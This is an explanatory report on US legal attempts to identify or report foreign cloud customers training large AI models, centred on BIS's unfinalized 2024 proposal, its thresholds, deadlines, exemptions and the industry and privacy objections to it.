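# US rules on foreign cloud customers as test cases for international notification

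## Foreign cloud tenants and the law the United States started from

In cloud computing, customers rent computers over a network. A customer opens an account with a provider, logs in from anywhere, and runs its work on machines in the provider's data centre. When the customer rents only processing, storage or network capacity and chooses what software to run on it, the service is called infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. AI developers buy a great deal of it because a training run, in which a model learns from data, can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and few companies own that many.

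Since 2021 the US government has tried several times to learn which foreigners rent cloud computing capacity, or to control the renting. It has proposed that cloud providers report foreign customers, offered trusted data-centre operators easier access to chips, sorted countries into tiers and attached conditions to export licences. These attempts bear on whether states could notify one another when a foreign company rents a large amount of computing power. A state can pass on only what it has found out, so it matters who had to report to whom.

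### The parties to a rental

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train a language model using chips in a Malaysian data centre owned by a Singaporean firm. A chip seller, perhaps Nvidia or a company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers, ships the hardware to Malaysia. The Singaporean firm is the data-centre operator, which owns the building and the servers and supplies power and cooling. A cloud provider, which may be the same firm or another that leases the servers, sells the computing capacity through accounts. A reseller buys capacity through one of those accounts and sells it to the Shanghai company. The Shanghai company is the tenant, the customer who uses computing power in a data centre it does not own.

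The tenant's engineers log in, send code and training data to Malaysia, start the run and monitor it over the network. When it ends, they download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Data has then crossed the border in both directions, but the chips crossed it only once, when the seller delivered them, possibly a year before anyone in Malaysia had heard of this tenant.

No single party sees the whole arrangement. The seller knows who bought the servers. The operator knows which provider leases them and how much electricity they draw. If there is a reseller, it may be the only one with the tenant's name and bank details, while the provider sees only the reseller's account. Authority is also divided. Malaysia can send inspectors to the building, Singapore can demand the operator's company records, China has jurisdiction over the tenant, and the United States claims continuing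 authority over the chips.

### Notification, licence and prohibition

A government can regulate such a rental in three ways. Under a notification rule, a firm must tell the government about a transaction but can usually go ahead without waiting for an answer. Under a licensing rule, the firm must get permission first. Under a prohibition, the transaction is banned and the firm cannot apply for permission. A notification rule for cloud rentals would be a tenancy notification, a duty to tell a government, or another state, that a certain customer is renting computing power of a certain kind or amount.

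The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, defines a licence in its *Definitions of Terms* as an authority it issues for an export or other regulated activity. A "License Exception" is a standing permission to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a licence.

The three overlap. Officials can make reporting a condition of a licence, and a licensing rule under which they refuse almost every application amounts to a prohibition. In some cases, the export rules require only a report. A foreign company whose technology contains a small share of controlled US technology (up to 25 percent by value, or 10 percent if it is bound for Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria) can treat the combined technology as outside US jurisdiction, but it must first file a one-time report.

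### Emergency powers and export control

US attempts to regulate foreign cloud customers have relied on two bodies of law. One is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Executive Order 13873, issued under IEEPA in May 2019, gave the Secretary of Commerce power over transactions in information and communications technology and services. The Secretary may prohibit a transaction under US jurisdiction that poses an undue or unacceptable risk, or allow it with safeguards. Commerce can open a review on its own or when another agency refers a case.

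BIS has run this programme since 2022. Its 2024 press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, lists two further executive orders among the bureau's authorities, 13984 of January 2021 and 14110 of October 2023. These orders applied the emergency powers to the customers of cloud providers.

The other body of law is export control. Its main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content, and certain foreign products made directly from specified US technology or software. The last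 category matters for AI because US companies design many of the leading chips and factories in Taiwan make them. A chip in a Malaysian data center can therefore remain under US jurisdiction for as long as it exists.

Jurisdiction alone does not create a duty to get a licence, and BIS warns readers not to confuse the two. A licence can be required only when there is also an event, normally an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. Whether that event needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

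The EAR rely heavily on lists of destinations called Country Groups. BIS's *Country Groups* has Group A for members of the international export-control arrangements and some other partners, a long Group B, Group D for countries of concern, and Group E for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Group D has five columns, for national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns, and for US arms embargoes. The arms embargo column, D:5, includes China and Russia and recurs throughout the rules on AI chips. The State Department decides which countries are under an arms embargo, and its list prevails over BIS's if they differ. A country can belong to several groups, as Taiwan does to A, B and D.

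Export control applies mainly to things that move, while emergency powers apply to dealings between people and firms, so a rental contract can fall under them as easily as a shipment.

### Why export law reached chips and left out rental

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), which is now in force, defines an export chiefly as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Letting someone run a program on a chip fits neither description.

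BIS took up the question in response to letters from companies. In an advisory opinion, the bureau answers one applicant based on the facts the applicant describes. It publishes some of these opinions with the names removed, and its *Advisory Opinions* list includes three on cloud computing, from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

The starting point is a 2009 BIS opinion. A company wrote in October 2008 to ask, among other things, whether selling computing capacity over the internet fell under the EAR. BIS (2009) replied in January that it did not, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider also sent the customer software or manuals that were not publicly available, those would be subject to the EAR. Because the capacity itself was a service, BIS concluded that the provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality,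 which has some importance for any later reporting rule.

The company had also asked about the data the machines produced. Under the EAR, an exporter is a person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending of an item abroad, and that authority belongs to a party that receives the primary benefit from the transaction. A foreign customer that downloads its results receives that benefit but is outside the United States. The provider may be in the United States, but it does not receive the primary benefit, so it is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent. On this reasoning, a foreign tenant can download its results without anyone being the exporter.

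The position changes when the customer is American. *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011), by the law firm Nixon Peabody, gives the example of a US company that stores controlled technical data with a US provider, and a third party in India who downloads it. The provider has only sold a service and the party in India is outside the country, so the US company, which benefits from the storage, would probably be held responsible for the unlicensed export.

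BIS also answered a question about a rule on remote use that the EAR then contained. License Exception APP let firms export fast computers without individual licences, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria got no access to them, "either physically or computationally". The applicant argued that a cloud sends each job to whichever machine is free, so nobody could tell whether a given user was on a restricted computer. BIS accepted this and said the condition did not apply to a cloud whose systems could not be told apart. It still applied to individual systems on which access could be identified.

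It is unclear how far that answer applies to AI. The 2008 letter described customers who stored data or ran "pre-determined programs" on a shifting pool of machines, whereas a large training run usually occupies a reserved block of machines for a long time. BIS cautioned that different facts might bring different obligations.

The second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with a provider whose foreign network administrators could see controlled technology that customers had uploaded. BIS concluded that a provider who is not an exporter cannot make a deemed export. The lawyer Clif Burns objected, in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), that the deeming rule exists to cover people who give foreigners access without exporting anything. Nixon Peabody concluded that the risk now lay with the customer, who could not shift it to the provider by contract.

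The third, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), extended the 2009 reasoning from raw computing capacity to finished programs. Under the opinion, a foreign user who runs software on a US server without downloading it has not received an export of that software. This applied even to certain encryption programs used by foreign governments. BIS left open the possibility that technology could be exported during such use.

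Under a rule BIS added in June 2016 for customers' data, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if the data is encrypted end to end to a set standard and the owner does not deliberately store it in a D:5 country. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) stresses that neither this rule nor the three opinions were meant to settle every case of cloud computing. The opinions depended on their facts and addressed providers more than users.

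They still settled a good deal in practice. Scott Wise, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, wrote in January 2026 that cloud companies had based their compliance on the 2009 view for nearly twenty years. Latham & Watkins notes that when BIS began restricting shipments of advanced chips to China and other countries of concern in 2022, customers there could generally still use the same chips over a network, if the chips were in the United States or in any other country to which they could be shipped without a licence. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under the 2018 statute.

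### What a provider knows

The 2009 opinion left one way for export law to apply to a cloud rental. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what US persons may do for others, whether or not any item under US jurisdiction is involved. At the time, US persons needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in or by a country in Group D:4 (the missile column), or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS confirmed that selling cloud capacity counted as a service under this rule. The missile rule depended on where the work took place or which country was behind it, regardless of the nationality of a user living elsewhere.

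The outcome then depends on what "knows" means. Under the EAR, knowing something includes being aware of a high probability that it is true or will happen. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of others, according to the definition quoted in a 2004 BIS proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. This "high probability" test has been in the EAR since 1996, according to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, and in the US law against foreign bribery since 1988. In both, it is aimed at people who deliberately avoid learning the facts.

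A cloud provider has no general duty to ask who its customers are, and the company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said that a provider cannot see what program a customer runs. Ordinary ignorance of this kind does not meet the test for knowledge. But a provider could hardly rely on ignorance if its sales staff had read a customer's plans for a missile guidance system and then stopped asking questions. The standard penalizes providers for ignoring warning signs, but it does not produce a list of tenants.

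### Six questions for describing a rule

The 2009 opinion required no report on an ordinary foreign tenant. The rules Washington has drafted since then differ in many details, but six questions are enough to compare them.

1. Who reports? It may be the chip seller, the operator, the cloud provider or the reseller, and each knows different things.
2. About whom? A rule can pick out tenants by where they log in, where they are incorporated, where their parent company has its headquarters, or who their beneficial owner is (the individual who in the end owns or controls them).
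3. What triggers the report? The opening of an account could do so, as could a certain quantity of computing power or a training run above a certain size.
4. What does the report contain? A name and address are the minimum, and a rule may add means of payment, the chips in use or the purpose of the work.
5. When does it go, and to whom? A report can come before the rental starts, within days of some event or once a year, and it can go to the regulator at home or to the chip seller, who may have to pass it on.
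6. What may the recipient do with it? An agency might only file the report. It might also have power to demand more, to order the provider to cut the tenant off, or to share what it has learned with another government.

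## What the 2024 proposal would have made cloud providers report

On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule for US cloud providers, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Each provider would have had to collect and check its foreign customers' details and keep them on file. It would also have had to report to BIS when it learned that a foreign customer was using its machines to train a sufficiently large AI model. The two requirements came from separate executive orders, and the earlier order did not mention AI.

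### Two executive orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to address foreign hacking. According to the text in the White House archive, foreign hackers were renting servers from US providers, then moving to new ones and destroying the evidence before US officials could get information through legal process. Foreign resellers made the hackers even harder to trace. The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose regulations requiring US providers to verify the identity of every foreigner who obtained an account. Commerce was also to propose a procedure for "special measures" that would let the Secretary bar or restrict the accounts of particular foreigners, or of people in countries where such abuse was common.

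Commerce asked for public comments in September 2021, after the 180 days had run out. It had still not proposed a rule when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) of that order (Federal Register, 2023) directed Commerce to make companies report on their own largest models and computing clusters. Section 4.2(c) gave Commerce 90 days to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign person who transacted with them to train a large model. Foreign resellers would supply the same information through the US provider. Section 4.2(d) required foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities. BIS combined these requirements with the unfinished work on the 2021 order and filed the proposal on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline.

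In section 4.2, the president used the Defense Production Act, a statute on industry and national defence, to require reports from AI companies. To require reports from cloud providers, he used IEEPA, the emergency statute, and relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that had been in force since 2015. A president can use IEEPA powers only to deal with the declared emergency. This probably explains why the cloud reporting duty covers only large models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity" ("covered models").

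### Which providers and which customers

The duties would have fallen on US persons that offer IaaS products. The proposal defined a US person as a US citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under US law, or anyone located in the United States. This included the foreign branches of US companies but not their foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies under foreign law. Commenters had argued in 2021 that including subsidiaries would go beyond the president's order, and BIS agreed. Whether the rule covered a US firm's data centre in Frankfurt could therefore depend on which company in the group held the contract with the customer. Some subsidiaries might still have come under the rule as foreign resellers if they sold capacity through an account with the parent.

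The proposed reporting duty depended on the provider's nationality, whereas export controls apply to the chip itself. In the earlier example, a Shanghai company rents chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean firm. If the Singaporean firm owns the servers and sells the capacity itself, no US provider is involved, and nobody would have had to report to BIS, even if every chip was subject to US export law. If the firm was reselling capacity from a US cloud company, the rule would have applied.

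The proposal counted any customer other than a US person as foreign. It did not use the export rules' Country Groups or otherwise distinguish allies from adversaries, so a provider would have had to identify a hospital in Oslo as well as a laboratory in Beijing.

Corporate customers were harder to classify, because a foreigner can rent through an American company. BIS therefore proposed looking at a customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over it or who own or control at least 25 percent of it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rule would not have applied to the account.

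Suppose a Chinese corporation with thousands of shareholders sets up a subsidiary in Delaware. If no individual owns 25 percent, the provider's duty depends on who has substantial control. If the chairman in Shanghai has it, the provider must identify him. If a manager who lives in California has it, she counts as a US person because she is in the United States, and the rule might not cover the account at all. BIS asked the public what "substantial control" should mean.

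### The customer identification programme

Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification programme suited to its size, its products and its risks. The model was the know-your-customer rules of other industries, which, as BIS put it in its press release, help firms deal with risks such as fraud, theft and support for terrorism. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to obtain at least:

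- the customer's legal name, and for a business every name under which it trades;
- its address, the places from which it will use the service and, for a company, the jurisdiction whose law governs it and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, down to the card number, account number or cryptocurrency wallet address;
- an email address and a telephone number;
- the IP addresses (network addresses) from which the customer reaches or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

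The last item is a running log, since a customer has no record of access on the day it signs up. The 2021 order also listed a national identification number. BIS left it out, reasoning that checking these numbers would unduly burden providers and that identities could be verified without them.

The provider would then have had to check what the customer told it. It could have used documents, other methods or both, provided that it reached "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". Its programme would also have had to set out when to refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks were under way, and when to close an account that the provider could not verify. The provider would have had to check beneficial owners in the same way, and to require customers to tell it when they added one.

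A provider would have had to keep the resulting records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, to give law enforcement time to request them. In most cases, the government would have learned a customer's name only by asking for it.

Cloud providers would have had to send BIS a certification form when the programme began and every year after that. Each provider would have described how it verified foreign customers and what tools it used to detect hacking and large training runs. It would also have reported the number of its customers, the number and locations of its foreign beneficial owners, and a list of its foreign resellers. For foreign customers it had failed to verify, it would have given the date it opened each account and the date it would close the account if the checks kept failing. A new provider would have had to file the form before opening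 its first account for a foreigner.

The regulatory text defines the programme as a set of written procedures and treats customer records as something the procedures produce. BIS could have demanded a copy of the programme, which providers would have had to hand over within ten days, assessed a provider's compliance and requested an audit, but no clause required routine delivery of the records. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary for clients, instead describes the programme as including a list of all foreign users with their names, addresses and financial information. If that were right, BIS could have obtained the list at any time by requesting a copy of the programme.

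### Resellers

Under the proposal, a US provider could have contracted with a foreign reseller only if the reseller kept its own customer identification programme that met the same standards. The provider would have collected its resellers' certifications and submitted them to BIS each year. If it received evidence that a reseller had no working programme or was making no good-faith effort to prevent abuse, it would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

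A reseller in Singapore would thus have had to follow a US standard or lose its supply. It would have kept its customers' names in its own files, under Singaporean law, while the US government would have had the reseller's procedures. The position of US resellers was simpler, because BIS treated them as providers in their own right and they could adopt the programme of the company whose capacity they sold.

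The proposal was less clear about capacity that is resold more than once. Its preamble, the explanatory part, describes a foreign reseller as someone with an account at a US provider, but the definition in the proposed regulation does not say with whom the account must be. If a Singaporean reseller sold capacity to a second firm in Dubai, which then sold it to the tenant, the Singaporean firm would have had to identify the Dubai firm as its customer. It is uncertain whether anyone would have had to make the Dubai firm identify the tenant.

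### Reporting a training run

Section 7.308 of the proposal, the tenancy notification, would have required a US provider to report to BIS whenever it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. As in export law, "knowledge" included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable. A transaction was covered if it was by, for or on behalf of a foreign person and resulted, or could result, in the training of a covered model. A transaction that started smaller was also covered if a later change meant it could produce such a model.

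BIS gave four examples:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's machines, and the planned specifications meet the technical conditions for a covered model.
- A US company invests in a foreign company and pays part of the investment in credits for its own computing infrastructure. It has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model.
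- A US company agrees to train a model for a foreign company. The planned model is too small to count, but once training has begun, a change in the procedure or new evidence of what the model can do gives the US company reason to believe that it will meet the conditions.
- A US company agrees to train a covered model for a foreign company on machines that stand in a third company's building. The US company must report, and the owner of the building need not.

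The investment example shows how broadly "transaction" could apply, since no one pays for the computing itself. Cloud companies often invest in AI developers partly by providing computing, and under the proposal they could not have treated such a deal as only an investment.

In all four cases, the US company is either building the model or has learned about it from the customer. The cases leave out the more common and more difficult situation, in which a customer rents many chips and starts training without disclosing its plans. Morrison Foerster concluded that the reporting duty would impose significant monitoring obligations on providers. The certification form supports that reading because it would have required providers to describe their tools for detecting training runs. BIS also asked for suggestions on red flags that would create a presumption that a foreign customer was training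 a covered model, but proposed none itself.

The words "could result" add to the uncertainty. A tenant that reserves an enormous cluster for a year could train a covered model on it, even if it says it will use the chips to run a finished model for its users. Read literally, the proposal would require a report for the reservation alone. On a narrower reading, which fits the examples better, the provider would also need some information about the customer's plans before it had to report.

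### What the report would contain

A report had two parts. The first identified the tenant, with much the same details the provider had collected at the start: names, addresses, jurisdiction, payment details, email, telephone and IP addresses with times of access. It also had to name the ultimate beneficial owner and give the locations the training request came from.

The second part had to describe the training run, including the estimated number of computational operations, the expected start and completion dates, and the model of the main AI chips. It also had to cover the policies for storing the trained weights securely and controlling access to them, and any incident in the previous four years in which someone had gained unauthorised access to weights or source code.

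A provider could have taken some of this information from its own systems. It knows which chips it has assigned, who pays and which addresses the customer logs in from. It can also calculate an upper limit on the number of operations by multiplying the speed of the chips by the hours in the contract. It would have had to ask the tenant for the planned end date, the number of operations the run would actually need, and the security of the weights once the tenant had downloaded them. It would then have had to certify the answers as "true, correct, and complete". If it later learned that a report had been wrong when filed, it would have had 15 days to correct it.

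Providers would not have had to report the model's purpose, its training data or the results of any tests. BIS would have known which company was running a training job and how large the job was, but would have had to ask separately what the model was for. The proposal would have let BIS demand further information about activities or risks that raised national security concerns.

### The missing threshold

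Section 7.308 of the proposal left out its most important number, which was how large a model had to be for the rule to cover it. A model was covered if it had capabilities that could help in cyberattacks and either met the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" (a broadly trained model with tens of billions of parameters that could pose serious security risks) or had other parameters of concern. The regulation added that a model would meet the definition if it met conditions that Commerce would set out later in interpretive rules, which an agency can usually issue without public comment. BIS said that the conditions might include a certain amount of computing power used in training, and that it would update them as the technology changed. Morrison Foerster warned that without narrow parameters the definition could cover any sufficiently large model.

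Order 14110 set interim numerical thresholds, to apply until Commerce decided on its own. Under section 4.2(c)(iii), a model counted if its training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster housed in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second between the machines and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. It is unclear whether meeting these thresholds would have triggered a report under the proposed regulation, which referred only to the interpretive rules. A new order revoked Order 14110 in January 2025 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*), which also ended the interim test.

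The interim test covered a foreign customer's training run only if both the run and the cluster were large. The same order applied the two measures separately to AI companies reporting on themselves. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever it trained the model, and any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, however it used the cluster. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. For foreign customers, the Federal Register text has no lower threshold for biology.

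### Whether a report would come in time

Under the proposal, a provider that rented directly to a foreign tenant had to file with BIS within 15 calendar days of a covered transaction or of learning that one had occurred. If the sale went through a foreign reseller, the reseller had the same 15 days to report to the provider, and the provider had to file with BIS within 30 days of the transaction. If BIS asked for more information, the provider had 15 days to respond.

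The interim test gives a way to compare these deadlines with the length of a training run. US export rules measure chip speed by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800. Dividing by 16, for 16-bit arithmetic, gives about 10^15 operations per second, so it takes about 100,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second.

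No training run uses all of a cluster's theoretical speed, because chips wait for data and for each other. If a run achieves 40 percent of that speed, the smallest qualifying cluster performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| H100s in one data centre | Theoretical speed (operations per second) | Days to reach 10^26 operations | Meets the cluster test |
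|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 3.2 × 10^19 | 90 | No |
| 50,000 | 5 × 10^19 | 58 | No |
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 29 | Yes |
| 200,000 | 2 × 10^20 | 14 | Yes |

Suppose the tenant signs with a foreign reseller and starts training the same day on 100,000 H100s, and the run ends on day 29. The reseller reports to the provider on day 15, and the provider files with BIS on day 30, a day after the run ends. With a direct rental, BIS could receive the report on day 15, when the run is about half done. If an official read it at once and asked a question, the answer could still come as late as day 30. On 200,000 chips, even a direct provider's first report could arrive after the run ended.

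This is close to the worst case. A tenant that wants 100,000 chips will usually sign well before the machines are ready, and the report would then reach BIS before training started. Larger runs would also last longer. At 3 × 10^26 operations, the 100,000 chips would be busy for almost three months. A provider could also always file early. But the proposal tied the filing date to the transaction and did not require a report before training started. For runs near the threshold, whether the government heard in time would have depended on the gap between the contract and the start of work.

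The definitions offered a possible way around this. A "transaction" included a transfer of value "whether proposed or completed", and the preamble referred to providers who know that they "will engage or have engaged" in one. BIS could have argued that a serious proposal was enough to start the deadline. But the example of the first foreign company included a signed agreement, and the deadline ran from a transaction "occurring".

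A reseller's deadline for telling the provider about a covered transaction could also fall after the provider's own report was due. The reseller had 15 days, which could start when it learned of the transaction, while the provider had 30 days from the transaction itself. A reseller that first learned on day 20 what its customer was doing could wait until day 35 to tell the provider, five days after the provider's deadline.

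The table shows another gap in the interim test. A tenant with 32,000 H100s reaches 10^26 operations in about 90 days and ends up with a model of the same size. Under the proposal, BIS would have received a report on that run in its first month, with two months still to go, even if the tenant had rented through a reseller. Under the interim test there would have been no report, because the cluster has only about a third of the required speed. That test would also have missed a tenant that divided its run between two data centres of 50,000 chips each, because the order counted only machines in a single data centre.

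The figure of 100,000 chips depends on how many bits each operation has. The order counted integer or floating-point operations without specifying this. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so about 50,000 of them would meet the cluster test at 8 bits. If Commerce had adopted the interim numbers, it would have needed to specify the number of bits so that providers near the threshold could know whether they had to report.

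### Exemptions, powers and penalties

A provider could have asked for an exemption from the customer identification rules. It would have needed an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", a set of procedures for spotting warning signs in accounts and acting on them. The Secretary of Commerce would have had to find the provider's practices good enough, after consulting the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. The Secretary would also have considered whether the provider shared data on abuse with other companies and voluntarily helped law enforcement. An exemption could have covered a particular foreign reseller, type of account or type of customer.

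No exemption extended to section 7.308, so a provider would have had to report training runs however good its deterrence programme was. An exempt provider would have had no duty to collect the beneficial owners' names when it opened the account, but would have had 15 days to find them once it learned of a covered run.

The proposal was less strict about foreign resellers than the president's order. Order 14110 directed Commerce to make providers bar foreign resellers from selling their products unless the resellers submitted reports. Under the proposal, a provider had to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that its resellers reported. If it found signs that a reseller had not done so, it had to notify the reseller and ask for proof of compliance or correction. The provider had to suspend the service only if the reseller still did not comply, and it could resume service once it had adequate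 assurances.

Section 7.308 was a notification rule rather than a licensing rule, because a tenant did not need BIS's permission to train and the provider did not have to wait for a reply. The special measures from the 2021 order were available against hackers and the countries or resellers that supplied them, but the legal test for using them concerned malicious cyber activity, and training a large model did not meet that test by itself. BIS could act less directly by assessing a provider's compliance and then opening a review under the 2019 order on communications technology, which would allow the Secretary to ban the transaction. Such a review takes time, and a 29-day training run might well have ended before the review did.

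Under IEEPA, failing to file, filing false information, or running no identification programme could bring a civil penalty of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a large training run the second figure would be greater, so a provider that failed to report a $100 million rental could have faced a $200 million penalty. A wilful violation was a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. According to the preamble, unintentional violations were more likely to lead to civil penalties.

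The proposed regulation, sections 7.300 to 7.310, did not provide for BIS to pass reports on to other governments. It mentioned foreign states mainly as possible sources of trouble. When deciding on special measures against a country, the Secretary would have had to consider whether the United States had a mutual legal assistance treaty with it (an agreement to help with each other's criminal investigations) and how successful US officials had been in getting information there.

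## Objections to the 2024 proposal and what became of it

BIS never finalized any part of the 2024 proposal. It took comments until 29 April 2024, and less than nine months later President Trump revoked the AI executive order that was the basis for the proposed training reports. The objections are still relevant because any government that wants to identify foreign cloud customers, for its own use or to notify another state, will face most of them.

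### The comments of 2021

Commerce received 21 comments on its September 2021 notice, which dealt only with hackers because the AI order was still two years away. The Bureau of Industry and Security summarised them in the 2024 proposal without naming the commenters. They generally supported identity checks on all prospective customers, and many wanted providers to keep records across a wide range of products. Most expected compliance to be expensive. At the time, providers normally asked for an email address and a way to pay, and what else they collected varied.

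Commenters disagreed about which companies the rule should cover. Many asked for the widest possible definition, to catch as much hacking as possible, while others wanted to leave out companies that sell finished software or development platforms. BIS chose a wide definition of IaaS that included free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors. It left out domain name registration, a setback for the many commenters who wanted US law enforcement to regain access to domain registrars' records, which had become harder to obtain under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

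BIS followed the comments on other points. It let providers fit their checks to their own risks, dropped national identification numbers and excluded the foreign subsidiaries of US companies. It also offered exemptions to providers with good security practices, although some commenters thought any exemption would defeat the purpose of the 2021 order.

### The letters of April 2024

Industry was cooler towards the second round, which came after the AI reporting duty was added to the identity checks. Several trade associations wrote jointly to the Secretary of Commerce in the *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) from CCIA, a trade group for technology companies. The i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure firms, signed that letter and filed its own comments, asking Commerce to reconsider and citing "grave concerns" about the likely harm. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your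 customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that Microsoft asked BIS to narrow the rule by removing "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and keeping only the most useful ones.

Privacy and consumer groups also wrote, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, which has long opposed unwarranted government access to communications data. The Global Network Initiative, which works on free expression and privacy in the technology industry, was "concerned about the approach" to collecting and disclosing user information. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) argued that the identity rules threatened consumers, online speech and commerce.

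The proposal worried American consumers because providers would have had to collect basic details from all prospective customers to find out which ones were foreign, even though they would have verified only the foreign ones. An American renting a server for a personal website would have had to provide a name, address, payment details and telephone number. BIS's main response was that providers would keep the records themselves and would have to secure them and limit access to employees who needed it. BIS also asked whether providers should have to delete the data on accounts that only Americans use.

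### Identity checks and determined actors

Some 2021 commenters told Commerce that the checks would fail because hackers are skilled enough to get around them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) also pointed to the drawbacks of identity checks as a deterrent. The institute saw more potential in letting providers earn an exemption through an abuse-deterrence programme, but thought this would work only if BIS gave them time to build a programme in good faith, specified its minimum contents, and gave them due process before taking an exemption away.

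The objection is strong for hacking, because a hacker may need only a small server for a few days and can pay with a stolen card under a borrowed name. It is much weaker for a large training run. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 100,000 H100s for 29 days costs about $140 million. A customer spending that much negotiates a contract, pays through a bank and deals with the provider's engineers for months, so a stolen identity would probably be detected.

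A real company with genuine papers can pass an identity check even if it is acting for someone else. If a Singaporean firm rented chips for its only client, in Shanghai, the provider would have checked the firm's owners, who might all be Singaporeans, and learned nothing about the client. A Delaware company with American owners could have done the same, and the provider would normally have had to collect its details but not verify them. The proposal did cover training "on behalf of" a foreigner, but only if the provider knew of the arrangement.

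Abuse-deterrence programmes may catch an account that attacks a bank, but their monitoring would not flag a company for training a model on chips it has paid for.

### Moving to a foreign provider

Commenters also warned in 2021 that the special measures, which would let the Secretary bar or restrict accounts, would lead foreigners to take their business to companies headquartered outside the United States. The same warning applies to the disclosure requirements, because a customer who dislikes giving the names of its owners and a log of its IP addresses can rent a server from a European or Chinese company instead.

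The proposal partly addressed concerns about competitiveness and cost. Before using a special measure, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to consider whether it put US providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. BIS had also looked to the Treasury's sanctions procedures as a model, as some commenters suggested, to limit the cost to business.

The better reply is that large tenants have fewer places to go. BIS assessed that four large providers dominated the IaaS market, and a customer who needs 100,000 connected chips has very few alternatives compared with one who needs a single server. But large tenants gain another option each time a foreign operator builds a large data centre, and the US loses information about any tenant who leaves. The critics were largely right on this point about any rule that one country imposes alone, though the number of customers who would have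 left can only be guessed.

### What a provider can see

The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said that a cloud provider cannot see what program a customer runs. This became a practical problem with the 2024 proposal, which would have required providers to report training runs they knew about or thought highly probable. A note by the law firm Akin, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), listed monitoring among the significant obligations that the proposal would place on providers.

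A provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without reading its code or data. It knows how many chips the customer has reserved, for how long, and whether fast links join them, and it can measure how much electricity they draw. Training usually keeps a large block of chips working in step for weeks, whereas a finished model serving the public tends to be busier by day than by night. These signs aren't conclusive, because a scientific simulation can look much like training, and a customer who wants to hide a training run can break it up or pad it with other work.

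A government could instead require providers to report any foreign customer that reserves more than a set amount of computing power, whatever its purpose. Providers would not have to guess about or monitor their customers' work, though the government would receive reports on many customers that train no AI models. The words "could result" in the proposal came close to a trigger based on size, but BIS also kept the knowledge test.

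### Data-protection law

The 2021 notice had asked about the GDPR and its Californian counterpart. Some commenters wanted assurance that providers could process customer data for the US rule without breaking either law. Others worried that the rule would disrupt negotiations then under way on data flows between the United States and other countries. BIS replied briefly in 2024 that it had tried to keep the rule consistent with national and international obligations, either because the law did not protect the information or because an exemption covered its collection.

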